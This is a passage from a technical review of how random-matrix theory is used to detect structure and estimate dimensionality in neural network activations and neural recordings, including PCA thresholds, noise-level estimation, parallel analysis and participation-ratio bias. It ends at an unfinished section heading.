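A direction with twice the variance of every other direction produces no outlier in the spectrum with 1,024 samples, but does with 16,384 samples of the same activations. A spectrum without outliers therefore shows at most that no spike is clearly above the threshold for that sample size. The activations could still have structure, including many weaker spikes.

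Solving the condition h > √γ for the sample size gives n > d/h². Until n passes this value, the data provide no information about the direction, a delay that Cocco and colleagues call retarded learning. Halving the excess variance quadruples the required sample size. In a layer of width 4,096, an excess of 1 requires more than 4,096 independent samples, while an excess of 0.1 requires about 410,000.

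This makes it risky to treat the bulk as noise, because a real direction below the threshold contributes to the bulk just as noise does. Ettori describes the bulk as noise-like, and the compression method discards it before retraining the network. Ettori also describes outliers as task-relevant directions, but the eigenvalue measures only how much the activations vary along a direction, so an outlier may be irrelevant to the task.

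The threshold isn't perfectly sharp in a finite sample. Johnstone and Paul put the width of the transition at order $n^{-1/3}$, which is about 0.04 for 16,384 samples and 0.1 for 1,024. Nadler explains that if the largest eigenvalue due to noise exceeds the one due to the spike, which can happen near the threshold, the first principal component suddenly switches to a random direction. Two samples from the same layer could therefore give completely different first components, even though the real direction is present in both.

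Some evidence of a weak spike remains in the spectrum as a whole. Johnstone and Paul describe a likelihood-ratio test that uses all the eigenvalues and has some power below the threshold, where the largest eigenvalue has none. But such evidence can be delicate. For example, with 16,384 samples, an excess variance of 0.4 raises the expected sum of the eigenvalues by 0.4, but the sum for pure noise has a standard deviation of about 0.7. An error of just 0.01% in the assumed noise variance would also shift the expected sum by 0.4, so the little power this statistic has in theory is hard to use on activations.

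Unequal noise variances raise the threshold further. Nadler gives a formula for this case, which *Limit theorems for sample eigenvalues in a generalized spiked population model* (2008) also treats. In the earlier example with noise variances of 0.5 and 1.5, Nadler's formula gives a threshold of about 2.03 for 16,384 samples, instead of 1.5, so a direction of variance 2 no longer produces an outlier.

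PCA can also miss directions with unusually little variance. Baik and Silverstein show that when γ is less than 1, a population eigenvalue below 1 − √γ produces an outlier below the bulk. With 16,384 samples, such a direction must have less than half the background variance to be visible. When there are fewer samples than dimensions, no low-variance direction produces an outlier.

### What labels can recover

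Labels can reveal a direction that can't be detected from the spectrum alone. Suppose half of the prompts contain true statements and half contain false ones, and the average activations of the two classes are $+\sqrt{h}\,u$ and $-\sqrt{h}\,u$, with noise of variance 1 around each. Without the labels, this is a spiked model with excess variance $h$. Nadler's results apply here because they allow the signal along $u$ to take only two values.

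With the labels, the researcher can subtract one class average from the other. Half of this difference is

$$w = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i y_i x_i,$$

where $y_i$ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one. The signal part of w is $\sqrt{h}\,u$. The noise part has variance 1/n in each of d coordinates, so its squared length is about d/n, or γ. The squared cosine between w and u is therefore about

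$$\frac{h}{h+\gamma},$$

which is positive for any h above zero. The squared cosine for PCA is smaller by γ/(h(h + γ)), and this difference is what creates the threshold. The labels supply the sign of the signal in every sample, so the signal adds up while the noise averages out. PCA has to work out the signs from the noisy activations themselves.

Consider 1,024 prompts and h = 1, so that the class averages are two noise standard deviations apart. The total variance along u is 2, well below the PCA threshold of 3. The squared cosine between w and u is 0.2, and classifying new activations by the sign of their projection onto w would be right about 67% of the time. Using u itself would give 84%, and the first principal component would do no better than chance.

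Showing that the classes differ is much easier than finding the direction of the difference. If the classes had the same average, the squared length of w would be about 4, with a standard deviation of about 0.09. With h = 1 it is about 5, which is overwhelming evidence of a difference, even though noise still accounts for 80% of it. In practice, a researcher could shuffle the labels many times to see how long w tends to be when the classes don't differ.

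*Sufficient principal component regression for pattern discovery in transcriptomic data* describes the same problem in genetics, where several methods use patients' outcomes to guide the search for patterns in gene expression. It states that PCA can't recover even a perfectly explanatory first component when there are fewer patients than genes. This is too strong if it means that PCA recovers nothing. With four times as many dimensions as samples, PCA's estimate of a spike with variance 10 still has a squared cosine of 0.66 with the true direction.

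Labels help only with directions along which the labelled classes differ, and using them can also produce false positives. With 1,024 samples in 4,096 dimensions, a linear classifier can fit almost any labels perfectly, even random ones, so only its accuracy on new samples counts as evidence.

Other prior knowledge can also lower the threshold. Cocco and colleagues report that when a direction's coordinates are all known to be zero or positive, a method that uses this fact works at up to twice the aspect ratio that ordinary PCA can handle, so it needs half as many samples.

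## How is the noise level estimated and how are components counted?

The formulas so far assume a known noise variance σ², but for activations it is unknown. An error of 0.5% in σ² is enough to make Johnstone's test reject the null hypothesis on pure noise most of the time. The researcher therefore has to estimate σ² from the same activations that may contain the structure, choose a cutoff, and count the components above it. Several procedures do this, and they can give very different counts on the same data.

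### Fitting the noise level to the spectrum

The average eigenvalue is a poor estimate of σ² when a few directions are strong. If one direction accounts for half of the total variance, the average is twice the noise variance. The median eigenvalue barely moves, so a common procedure starts there:

1. Take the median of the nonzero eigenvalues and divide it by the median that the Marchenko–Pastur law gives for noise of variance 1. The result is the estimate of σ².
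2. Compute the bulk edge, σ²(1 + √γ)².
3. Count the eigenvalues above the edge.

The division in the first step matters because the law is skewed. For 16,384 samples of a layer of width 4,096, its median is about 0.916. Using the raw median as σ² would put the edge at 2.06 instead of 2.25, and about 90 noise eigenvalues would count as signal. Leaving out the zero eigenvalues also matters, because with 1,024 samples three quarters of the eigenvalues are zero, which makes the median of the full list zero.

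The procedure is circular because it assumes that the eigenvalues near the median are noise, which none of the three steps checks, and then calls anything much larger signal. For γ = 0.25, the edge is always 2.25/0.916, or about 2.46, times the median, so the procedure just counts the eigenvalues above that multiple, whatever the spectrum's shape. For example, if each of 4,096 sample eigenvalues is 2% smaller than the one before it, the procedure reports about 2,000 signal directions, although the spectrum has no flat background.

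One way to avoid this circularity is to compare the fitted curve with the whole band of eigenvalues. Once γ is known, the Marchenko–Pastur law has only one free parameter, σ², which stretches the curve without changing its shape. For γ = 0.25, the upper edge must be nine times the lower edge, and nearly all the eigenvalues must lie between them. In the example with 2% steps, only about 110 of the 4,096 do, so the noise model is wrong and the count of 2,000 is meaningless. The comparison can also reveal less obvious failures. If half of the coordinates have noise variance 0.5 and half have 1.5, the eigenvalues have a standard deviation of about 0.71, while the Marchenko–Pastur law with the same mean gives 0.5.

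*Estimation of the number of spiked eigenvalues in a covariance matrix* (Ke, Ma and Lin, 2020) turns this comparison into an estimation method called bulk eigenvalue matching. The method discards the top and bottom fifths of the nonzero eigenvalues and plots each remaining one against its expected position under the Marchenko–Pastur law with σ² = 1. If the noise has the same variance in every direction, the points lie on a straight line through the origin whose slope estimates σ². The cutoff for counting components is the bulk edge plus a small Tracy–Widom margin, which controls the chance of counting too many. In a simulated example with 1,000 samples in 500 dimensions, ten spikes and a true noise variance of 2, the slope was 2.04.

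The eigenvalues left out of the fit can be used to check it. A few spikes can't move the smallest eigenvalues much, so the bottom fifth should follow the fitted line. Ke and colleagues also cite a theorem that, with flat noise and a few spikes, the gap between the observed and predicted cumulative distributions is of order $1/\sqrt{n}$. That is roughly 1% for 16,384 samples, so a misfit that is obvious on a plot is unlikely to be chance.

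When noise variances differ across coordinates, Ke and colleagues assume that the variances follow a gamma distribution, a flexible family of curves for positive numbers. They fit its mean and spread to the middle eigenvalues and find the cutoff by simulation. They report that this model suits gene-expression and genetic-variation data. But a model with two free parameters can match more spectra than a model with one, so a good fit is weaker evidence. Even a perfect fit to the flat law would not rule out real directions below the detection threshold.

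### A cutoff that minimises reconstruction error

A researcher may want to remove noise from an activation matrix rather than test for structure. In *The Optimal Hard Threshold for Singular Values is 4/sqrt(3)*, Gavish and Donoho (2013) model the data as a low-rank signal matrix plus independent noise of equal variance. They look for the singular value cutoff that minimizes the sum of squared errors between the reconstructed matrix and the signal.

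For a square matrix, the answer follows from the spike formulas. Set the noise variance to 1 and divide the matrix by √n. A signal component with singular value x, greater than 1, then appears in the data with singular value y = x + 1/x. Its left and right singular vectors are both tilted away from the true ones, and the product of the two cosines is 1 − 1/x². Dropping the component leaves a squared error of x². Keeping it leaves

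$$y^2 + x^2 - 2xy\left(1-\frac{1}{x^2}\right).$$

Keeping a component is better when y is less than 2x(1 − 1/x²), which simplifies to x² > 3. The corresponding observed value is √3 + 1/√3 = 4/√3, or about 2.309, while the bulk edge on this scale is 2. A component just above the edge has x close to 1, so keeping it leaves an error of about 5 and dropping it leaves an error of about 1. The component is real, but its estimated direction is so inaccurate that including it makes the reconstruction worse.

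In the original units, the cutoff for a square matrix is 2.309σ√n. If σ is unknown, Gavish and Donoho estimate it from the median singular value and the Marchenko–Pastur median, which turns the rule into 2.858 times the median singular value. For other shapes with γ up to 1, the cutoff on the eigenvalues of the sample covariance is

$$\sigma^2\left(2(1+\gamma)+\frac{8\gamma}{1+\gamma+\sqrt{\gamma^2+14\gamma+1}}\right).$$

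If there are more dimensions than samples, the researcher transposes the matrix first. For 16,384 samples in 4,096 dimensions, the eigenvalue cutoff is 3.09, compared with an edge of 2.25, and the multiplier for the median singular value is 1.837. Someone who instead used 2.858, the multiplier for a square matrix, would discard every eigenvalue below about 7.5.

Across signals of a given rank, this rule's worst-case error is 3 units per component, compared with 5 for keeping exactly the true number of components. Gavish and Donoho show that shrinking the retained singular values can reduce the worst-case error to 2. But the rule isn't a significance test, and the number of components it keeps is not an estimate of how many exist. For example, with 16,384 samples, a direction of variance 2 produces an outlier at 2.5, far outside what flat noise can produce, and the rule discards it. The rule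 also assumes flat noise. Donoho, Gavish and Romanov later developed ScreeNOT, which has the same goal but handles correlated noise.

### Shuffling each coordinate

Parallel analysis replaces the formula for the noise with noise made from the data. Horn introduced it in 1965 using simulated Gaussian variables, and Buja and Eyuboglu proposed the now-popular version in 1992:

1. Centre the activation matrix and compute its singular values.
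2. Shuffle the entries within each column separately. Each coordinate keeps its own values, but values from the same token no longer line up.
3. Compute the singular values of the shuffled matrix, and repeat the shuffle, typically 19 times.
4. Keep the first component if its singular value exceeds the largest singular value of all 19 shuffled matrices. Then compare the second with the second, and so on, stopping at the first failure.

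If the coordinates are independent and the samples are interchangeable, the original matrix is statistically equivalent to another shuffle, so its largest singular value has a 1 in 20 chance of being the highest of the 20. The researcher doesn't need to know σ² or assume that the coordinates have equal variances.

Practitioners used parallel analysis for decades without a proof that it works when signal is present. Dobriban (2017), in *Permutation methods for factor analysis and PCA*, supplied one for large matrices. Write the activation matrix as signal plus noise. Shuffling leaves the distribution of the noise unchanged, but it scatters the signal. A signal component with singular value θ becomes a rough matrix whose largest singular value is only about

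$$\theta\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}\right),$$

or about 2% of θ for 16,384 samples in 4,096 dimensions. The shuffled data therefore look almost like the noise alone, and the method keeps the components that clearly exceed the noise.

The proof requires each component to involve many coordinates. If a component lies entirely on one coordinate, shuffling that column leaves its singular value unchanged, so the component also appears in the null data and the method doesn't count it. The same happens to the mean direction if the researcher doesn't centre the activations, because shuffling a column doesn't change its mean.

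Strong components cause a different error, because shuffling preserves the total variance and so turns their variance into noise. If a strong component accounts for half of the total variance and involves all coordinates equally, the shuffled matrix has twice the true noise variance. With 16,384 samples, its edge is 4.5 instead of 2.25. A second direction with variance 3 produces an outlier at 3.375, which is well above the true noise edge but is hidden below the shuffled one. Dobriban named this effect shadowing. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Dimension under Heavy-Tailed and Mixed-Signals* (2026) also describes existing versions of parallel analysis as sensitive to large signals, and calls the conditions of Dobriban's proof restrictive.

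Dobriban and Owen (2017), in *Deterministic parallel analysis*, replace the shuffles with a calculation. They put the measured variances of the coordinates into the generalised Marchenko–Pastur equation and use the resulting bulk edge as the cutoff. This gives similar results to shuffling in their simulations and is 10 to 15 times faster. To counter shadowing, they also give a version that subtracts each accepted component, recomputes the variances and the edge, and tests the next component. In simulations with 500 samples, 300 dimensions and two real components, the version without subtraction began to miss the weaker component when the stronger one was about five times as strong. Subtraction fixed this, but it led the method to select slightly too many components on average.

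On real data, subtraction can go badly wrong. Dobriban and Owen analysed 9,730 genetic variants in 1,043 people from 51 populations and obtained these counts:

| Procedure | Components |
|---|---|
| Parallel analysis by shuffling | 212 |
| Calculated edge | 122 |
| Calculated edge, with subtraction | 1,042 |
| The same, keeping only well-estimated components | 4 |

None of the four counts is the number of dimensions in the data. The shuffling method counted more components than the calculated edge because it compared the 212th singular value with the 212th shuffled one, which lies inside the bulk. With subtraction, each accepted component lowered the estimated noise, so the next component was accepted too, until none were left. This repeats the circularity of the fitted edge at every step, and the resulting count of 1,042 is the rank of the centred matrix. The last procedure uses a stricter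 cutoff, similar to Gavish and Donoho's. Dobriban and Owen saw clusters in plots of at least the first eight components, so they consider 4 conservative and the other counts too high.

Another way to deal with a dominant component is to include it in the null model. *Uncovering functional brain signature via random matrix theory* (Almog, Buijink and colleagues, 2018) does this for gene expression recordings from neurons in the biological clock of mice, where all the cells share a daily rhythm. The null model includes both the measured shared trend and noise at the observed level, because the two together determine the spectrum. Comparing the data with this model revealed two negatively correlated groups of neurons. For activations, one could similarly keep a known dominant direction in the simulated data and test whether the real data contain any structure beyond it.

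Even when it works as intended, parallel analysis tests a narrow hypothesis, that the coordinates are independent. The coordinates of a trained layer are correlated for many reasons, so a rejection doesn't by itself imply that a few directions dominate. The result also depends on the choice of coordinates. Rotating the activations leaves every eigenvalue of the sample covariance unchanged, but it changes the variances of the individual columns and therefore the null spectrum. The shuffle also treats samples as interchangeable, so it destroys any similarity between neighbouring tokens.

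### Flipping signs when the noise is uneven

Shuffling also fails when some samples are noisier than others. In the earlier example of pure noise with variance 0.5 in half of the rows and 1.5 in the other half, the true bulk edge is about 2.48. Shuffling each column mixes quiet and noisy rows, so every shuffled row has an average variance of about 1 and the edge falls to 2.25. More than 80 eigenvalues of the unshuffled noise lie above 2.25. *Selecting the number of components in PCA via random signflips* (Hong, Sheng and Dobriban, 2020) gives an example with one real component and noise that varies across both rows and columns, in which shuffling selects eleven components.

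Hong and colleagues instead leave every entry in place and flip its sign with probability one half. This keeps the pattern of noise variances, while the random signs break up the signal's low-rank structure. The rest of the procedure is the same as in parallel analysis, except that they recommend comparing every component with the largest singular value of the flipped matrices when the main concern is counting too many components. If the data are pure noise, requiring a component to exceed the largest singular value of each of 19 sign-flipped matrices keeps the chance of finding any component at or below 5%, for matrices of any size.

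This guarantee assumes that the noise entries are independent and that each is distributed symmetrically around zero. Activations after a ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero, are usually skewed even after centring. Hong and colleagues prove that the method can still select the right number of components in large matrices without this symmetry, but the exact 5% guarantee no longer applies. Flipping signs also doesn't remove shadowing, because it preserves the size of every entry and so turns a strong component into noise, just as shuffling does. But sign flips are better than shuffling when activation vectors vary in length from token to token, because they leave each vector's length unchanged.

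Hong and colleagues also describe biwhitening, a method by Landa and colleagues that rescales the rows and columns until uneven noise behaves like noise of equal variance. The researcher can then use the ordinary bulk edge to count components. Rescaling also changes the signal, so the components above the edge describe the rescaled activations, and their shares of variance may differ from those in the original layer.

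### Compressing BERT with a fitted edge

In *RMT-KD*, Ettori, Darabi and colleagues (2025) use a fitted Marchenko–Pastur edge to shrink neural networks. They train a network until it reaches a target accuracy, run 10% of the training set through it, and compute the covariance of one layer's activations. They start the noise variance σ² at the median eigenvalue and adjust it to minimise the squared distance between the eigenvalue histogram and the Marchenko–Pastur curve. They then insert a fixed linear layer that projects the activations onto the eigenvectors whose eigenvalues exceed the edge, and shrink the later layers to match.

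Next comes self-distillation, in which the smaller network trains on the original task while also learning to match the output probabilities of the network from before the cut. The loss is

$$L = \alpha\,\mathrm{CE} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{old}}\,\|\,p_{\text{new}}),$$

where CE is the usual classification loss, KL measures how far the new output probabilities are from the old ones, and α sets the balance. The procedure then moves on to the next layer.

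For BERT-base, a 12-layer language model trained from scratch, the main results table reports 80.9% fewer parameters and a 1.8% gain in accuracy, averaged over three language tasks. In the same table, DistilBERT, an established compressed version of BERT, has 42.7% fewer parameters and a 0.2% gain. Ettori repeats the BERT-base figures in the thesis summary, but the abstract of the original paper gives a reduction of up to 80% with a 2% loss of accuracy. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy.

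The method is less convincing for counting signal directions. Ettori and colleagues also started the fit from other quantiles of the eigenvalues. Higher quantiles raised the edge and removed more directions, until accuracy fell sharply. The best balance was at the 40% to 50% quantile. If the histogram clearly determined σ², the fit would reach the same σ² from any reasonable starting point. The dependence on the quantile suggests that the Marchenko–Pastur curve fits the spectrum poorly or that the fitting barely moves σ² from where it starts. In practice, the researcher tunes the quantile for accuracy, much like the percentage of variance to keep in ordinary PCA.

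The paper reports no measure of how well the curve fits the band. It does note that deeper layers depart from the Wigner semicircle law, but that law describes symmetric matrices with independent entries. The spectrum of a sample covariance matrix would depart from it even if the activations were pure noise, unless there were far more samples than dimensions. The deeper layers also have smoothly decaying spectra with more eigenvalues above the edge. Ettori and colleagues interpret this as an accumulation of task-relevant information, but a fitted edge also gives a large count when a spectrum decays smoothly and has no flat background.

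The accuracy after retraining also doesn't show that the discarded directions were noise. Retraining, guided by the larger network's outputs, lets the network move necessary information into the remaining directions. The discarded directions may also hold information that these three tasks don't require, such as details of grammar or topic. And retrained networks can stay accurate after large cuts made without any random-matrix cutoff. BERT-of-Theseus, another method in the same table, removes 48.3% of the parameters with a gain of 0.6%.

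A fairer test would keep the same number of directions, chosen at random or from the bulk, and retrain in the same way. The paper doesn't include this comparison. If the random choice did much worse, the outliers would at least be more useful than the average direction. To find out whether the original network used the discarded directions, the researcher would have to remove them and measure how much performance drops before retraining, as Wang and colleagues did for attention outputs and the residual stream.

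## How do too few samples make activations look low-dimensional?

Small samples bias the participation ratio downwards, even though it doesn't need a noise estimate or a cutoff as a count of components does. For pure noise, we can calculate the size of this bias.

If the noise has variance 1, the d sample eigenvalues average about 1, so the square of their sum is about d². Their squares average about 1 + d/n, so the sum of the squares is about d(1 + d/n). Dividing the first by the second gives

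$$\mathrm{PR}_{\text{naive}} \approx \frac{d^2}{d(1+d/n)} = \frac{nd}{n+d},$$

where "naive" means that the researcher puts the sample eigenvalues straight into the formula. For 1,024 noise vectors in a layer of width 4,096, the result is about 819, although the true value is 4,096. With 16,384 vectors it is about 3,277, which is still 20% too low. The error falls below 1% only with more than 400,000 vectors.

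### The bias for structured activations

The same bias affects activations that do have structure. If the activation vectors are centred and have roughly equal lengths, the reciprocal of the population participation ratio is roughly the average squared cosine similarity between two independently drawn vectors. This average is high in a space with few effective dimensions, because two random vectors there tend to overlap.

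The naive estimate averages over all n² pairs of vectors in the sample, including the n pairs that match a vector with itself. Those pairs have a cosine of exactly 1, whatever the true dimension. They make up a fraction 1/n of the total, so

$$\frac{1}{\mathrm{PR}_{\text{naive}}} \approx \frac{1}{n} + \frac{1}{\mathrm{PR}}.$$

The formula gives these naive values:

| True participation ratio | n = 50 | n = 1,024 | n = 16,384 |
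|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14 | 20 | 20 |
| 200 | 40 | 167 | 198 |
| 2,000 | 49 | 677 | 1,782 |
| 4,096 | 49 | 819 | 3,277 |

With 50 prompts, a layer with 200 effective dimensions and one with 2,000 have almost the same estimated dimensionality, because both estimates mostly reflect the number of prompts.

Chun and colleagues derive a more general law that covers sampling neurons as well as inputs. The reciprocal of the naive value is about 1/samples + 1/neurons + 1/true value, where the true value is now the one for unlimited samples and neurons. For 50 prompts, 4,096 coordinates and a true value of 200, this again gives about 40. The neuron term matters when a neuroscientist records a few hundred cells from a large brain region. A researcher studying a language model usually has every coordinate of the layer, so only the bias from sampling prompts needs to be removed.

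Vectors of unequal length make the bias worse. In the version of the law that allows for this, n shrinks to

$$\frac{\left(\sum_i |x_i|^2\right)^2}{\sum_i |x_i|^4},$$

which is the participation ratio of the squared lengths. If one of 50 activation vectors is ten times as long as the others, this number is about 2.2. The naive participation ratio would then be about 2 even if the other 49 vectors pointed in completely different directions.

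Researchers can handle this bias by giving the null model the same small sample or by correcting the dimensionality estimate itself. *Random neural networks match observed dimensionality of neural population recordings* (2026) takes the first approach. It derives a correction for random networks observed in a limited number of contexts, so that an experiment with few contexts can be compared with a random network observed in the same number.

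### Leaving out the self-comparisons

Since the bias comes from comparing vectors with themselves, Chun and colleagues average only over distinct vectors. If the population mean is known to be zero, the estimate for a fully observed layer is

$$\widehat{\mathrm{PR}} = \frac{\sum_{i\ne j}|x_i|^2|x_j|^2}{\sum_{i\ne j}(x_i^\top x_j)^2}.$$

Once divided by the number of pairs, the numerator and denominator are each correct on average for any distribution if the vectors are independent. In practice the mean is unknown, and subtracting the sample mean would make the vectors slightly dependent. The full formula therefore includes averages over three and four distinct vectors, so it needs at least four prompts. When the neurons are also a sample, the formula also leaves out comparisons of a neuron with itself.

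The correction can work with few prompts. For 50 vectors of Gaussian noise in 4,096 dimensions, the naive value is about 49, but the corrected value is typically within about 4% of 4,096. This is possible because 50 vectors form 1,225 distinct pairs, and each pair gives a noisy estimate of the same average squared cosine.

The ratio of two unbiased estimates still has a small bias, and the correction isn't always an improvement. Suppose one direction holds half the variance and the rest is spread thinly over thousands of others, so the true participation ratio is about 4. Chun and colleagues' approximations imply that, with 50 Gaussian samples, the corrected estimate is about 8% too high on average, with a standard deviation of about 20%. The naive estimate is only about 1% too low, because two errors nearly cancel. The correction matters most when the true value is comparable to the number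 of prompts or larger.

Chun and colleagues tested the method on a Llama 3 base model with 4,096 coordinates per layer. They took 483 sentences in each of nine languages from FLORES+, a translation dataset, and recorded the activation at the last token of each sentence. They then compared estimates from random subsets with those from all 483 sentences. Correcting only for sampled sentences worked as well as the full correction, but correcting only for sampled neurons was no better than the naive estimate.

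With 10% of the sentences, about 48 per language, the naive estimates were far too low in every layer. They still showed the right overall profile, with dimension rising towards the middle layers and then falling. The reciprocal law predicts this, because using the same n for every layer preserves their order. But it also shrinks the differences between layers. With 48 sentences, layers with true values of 100 and 200 would come out at about 32 and 39, so a doubling would look like a 19% increase. The corrected profile showed finer differences between layers that were not visible in the naive one.

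The naive numbers are therefore useful for ranking layers measured on the same prompts, but not for comparing layers across studies with different sample sizes. The corrected numbers apply only to the sampled distribution, here the last tokens of translated sentences. The formula also assumes independent samples, and tokens from the same passage are not independent.

### Subspaces that fail on new prompts

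Many claims are about a particular subspace as well as its dimension. The simplest way to check the subspace is to estimate it from half of the data and measure how much variance it captures in the other half. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (Bell, 2026) shows that a subspace estimated from a small sample can fail this test badly.

Bell studied gradients rather than activations. Each gradient measures how the model's prediction loss changes with each coordinate of a hidden state. Bell computed the covariance of these gradients from 200 short text prefixes, in the middle of Mistral-7B, a model of width 4,096. The top 128 directions held over 99% of the total variance. Some of this concentration is unavoidable, because 200 vectors span at most 200 dimensions. Bell points out that 200 equal eigenvalues would put 64% of the variance in the top 128. Independent Gaussian noise would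 put about 72% there, because sampling makes the eigenvalues unequal.

The observed 99% is well above both figures, so a comparison with flat noise would have rejected the null model. But when Bell drew 400 prefixes and split them in half, the result did not carry over:

| Model | Top 128 directions, same half | Same directions, other half | Random 128 directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 99.3% | 6.7% | 3.1% |
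| Qwen3-14B | 99.7% | 5.3% | 2.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 99.5% | 6.2% | 2.5% |

The directions from one half did only a little better than chance on the other half. This may be because the gradients for different prefixes were nearly orthogonal but had very different lengths. Each large eigenvalue would then come mostly from one prefix, and the 128 longest gradients could account for 99% of the total without sharing any subspace.

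For models of up to about 3 billion parameters, Bell used 2,000 prefixes, and the top 128 directions held 53% to 67% in the models listed. In larger models the share jumps to 99%, but the sample size also falls tenfold, so the jump does not show that gradients become more concentrated as models grow. Bell therefore treats the 99% as a property of the calibration sample, not as evidence of a stable subspace.

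The failure also makes an intervention in the same paper harder to interpret. Removing the 128 directions from Mistral-7B's hidden state barely changed its predictions, while keeping only those directions ruined them. If the subspace is close to arbitrary, many other sets of 128 directions out of 4,096 might give the same results. Repeating the intervention with random subspaces would test this.

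The split-half check removes the inflation that PCA creates by fitting its directions to the sample. But it can understate real structure. The earlier spike had a variance of 4, for example, but its estimated direction had a variance of only about 1.71 in fresh data. A poor split-half result therefore means that PCA has not located a subspace from this sample, though one may still exist.

### Noise that makes the dimension too high

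Sampling error can also raise the participation ratio. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) measures the participation ratio of a table with one row per token, where each row is that token's hidden state averaged over several contexts. Averaging over only a few contexts leaves noise in every row, which adds a little variance in all directions. For example, if the true spectrum of a layer of width 768 has 100 eigenvalues equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0, adding noise of variance 0.05 in every direction raises the participation ratio from 100 to about 171.

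Oskin identifies both this upward bias and a downward one. Sample eigenvalues are more spread out than population eigenvalues, which makes the participation ratio too low. The two biases may not cancel. Variation between contexts differed by a factor of 700 across the eight training runs compared, so the upward bias could have inflated the ratio more in some runs than in others.

Oskin splits the contexts into two halves, builds a table from each, and computes the covariance between the two tables instead of within one, so that noise independent between the halves contributes nothing on average. This changed each dimension estimate by less than one. In the first five layers, the runs that trained successfully averaged about 98 to 107 dimensions and the failed runs about 30 to 46, so the correction did not affect the comparison.

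The split addresses only noise in the rows, although Oskin presents it as a remedy for both biases. If the tokens are a sample from a larger vocabulary, both tables contain the same tokens, so the bias from comparing each token with itself remains. Removing that bias requires comparing distinct tokens, as Chun and colleagues' method does. Their formula can address both biases at once by multiplying values from two independent measurements and leaving out the self-comparisons.

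### Concept vectors and steering vectors

Researchers often represent a concept by subtracting the average activation on one set of prompts from the average on a contrasting set. They call this difference a steering vector when they add it to a model's activations to change its behaviour. When they run PCA on several such vectors, the sample size is the number of vectors.

A set of k difference vectors spans at most k dimensions, or k − 1 after centring, no matter how many prompts went into each vector. So the fact that 20 centred concept vectors lie in a 19-dimensional subspace of a 4,096-dimensional layer is not evidence that the concepts are low-dimensional.

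A participation ratio of 6 would be more informative, since 20 independent noise vectors would give about 20 without centring and 19 with it. But the null model must construct its vectors in the same way as the experiment. Suppose a researcher subtracts the same neutral average from each of 20 concept averages, and all 21 averages are independent noise of equal variance. Every difference vector then contains the same subtracted noise, so any two have a cosine of about 0.5. Without centring, the first component explains about 52% of the total and the participation ratio is about 3.5. Centring the 20 vectors removes the shared noise, and using a separate neutral set for each concept avoids introducing it.

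A better test of a shared concept space is to leave some concepts out. With 20 concept vectors, for example, a researcher can find the subspace spanned by 15 of them and measure how much of the squared length of the other five lies inside it. For random vectors in 4,096 dimensions, that share would be about 15/4,096, or 0.4%. A much larger share would suggest that the concepts have directions in common, provided that the vectors don't share prompts or a reference average.

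### The dispute over visual cortex

Estimating a whole spectrum from limited samples is harder than estimating one participation ratio. A dispute about mouse visual cortex shows how much the answer can depend on the method. In *High-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex*, Stringer, Pachitariu and colleagues (2019) reported that the variance of the i-th principal component was proportional to 1/i, a power law with exponent 1. They argued that a smooth neural code, in which similar images produce similar responses, needs an exponent of at least 1, while an efficient code needs the spectrum to be as flat as possible. An exponent of exactly 1 would be the best compromise, so even a small bias in the estimate affects the conclusion.

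The main recordings covered about 10,000 neurons and 2,800 natural images, each shown at least twice. *Exploring neural manifolds across a wide range of intrinsic dimensions* notes that the estimated dimension rose with the number of images, from about 30 for sets of 32 images to about 1,000 for the set of 2,800. This is the pattern expected when the number of images limits the rank, although the variance within those dimensions can still be a real response to the images.

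Stringer and colleagues used cross-validated PCA (cvPCA) to separate that response from noise. The method first finds principal directions in the responses. For each direction, it measures the response to each image in two separate presentations, multiplies the two measurements, and averages the products across images. Noise that is independent between presentations averages out.

Pospisil and Pillow (2024), in *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex*, object that noise still affects which directions cvPCA picks out. Suppose that the images cause variances of 4 and 1 along two perpendicular directions, and that noise adds 10 along the second. The total variances are 4 and 11, so cvPCA ranks the second direction first and returns 1 and 4 instead of 4 and 1. It also can't estimate more eigenvalues than there are images, because both presentations use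 the same images. This second limitation is the important one for a language model. Running the same prompt twice normally gives the same activations, so cvPCA would have no noise to remove and would return the ordinary PCA spectrum. The data therefore have to be split between different prompts instead of between repeats of the same prompts.

Pospisil and Pillow instead estimate the averages of successive powers of the signal eigenvalues, without bias from noise or the number of images. They then fit a chosen curve for the spectrum to these averages. In simulations based on the mouse recordings, where the spectrum followed an exact power law, cvPCA consistently gave an exponent that was too low, while their method recovered the true one. Chun and colleagues count this work among earlier corrections that need strong assumptions about the data, but Pospisil and Pillow say they proved that their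 estimates of the averages are unbiased for any distribution with finite moments.

The method favoured a broken power law for the original recordings, with a shallow slope for the largest eigenvalues and a steeper slope for the rest. *The cortical critical power law balances energy and information* reports exponents of about 0.5 for the first ten eigenvalues and about 1.2 after that. The peer-reviewed version, *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in the visual cortex* (2025), concludes that the representation is substantially lower-dimensional than the original work suggested.

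Whether it is lower-dimensional depends on the measure. For 10,000 eigenvalues and these rounded exponents, the two spectra compare as follows:

| | Exponent 1 throughout | Broken power law |
|---|---|---|
| Variance in first 10 components | 30% | 30% |
| Variance in first 100 components | 53% | 64% |
| Participation ratio | 58 | 78 |

The broken law concentrates more variance in the first hundred components, but its participation ratio is higher because its largest eigenvalues are more equal.

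The evidence for the steeper tail is also less direct than the evidence about the largest eigenvalues. In the broken spectrum above, the eigenvalues after the hundredth contribute 36% of the total variance but less than 1% of the sum of squared eigenvalues, and even less of the sums of higher powers. The averages used in the fit therefore depend little on the tail's exact shape, and the estimated slope relies on assuming that one power law covers the whole tail.

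The shape of the spectrum's far tail remains uncertain, and evidence from other species doesn't settle it. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* reports an exponent close to 1 in macaques, but it uses cvPCA and has only 166 neurons, which it lists as a limitation. *Universal scale-free representations* (2024) reports that visual information in human cortex is spread across the full range of dimensions, and argues against concentrating on a few high-variance ones. Pospisil and Pillow's simulations give good support for their finding that cvPCA is biased, which weakens the case for an exponent of exactly 1 in mice.

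## What do correlated tokens do to the noise spectrum?

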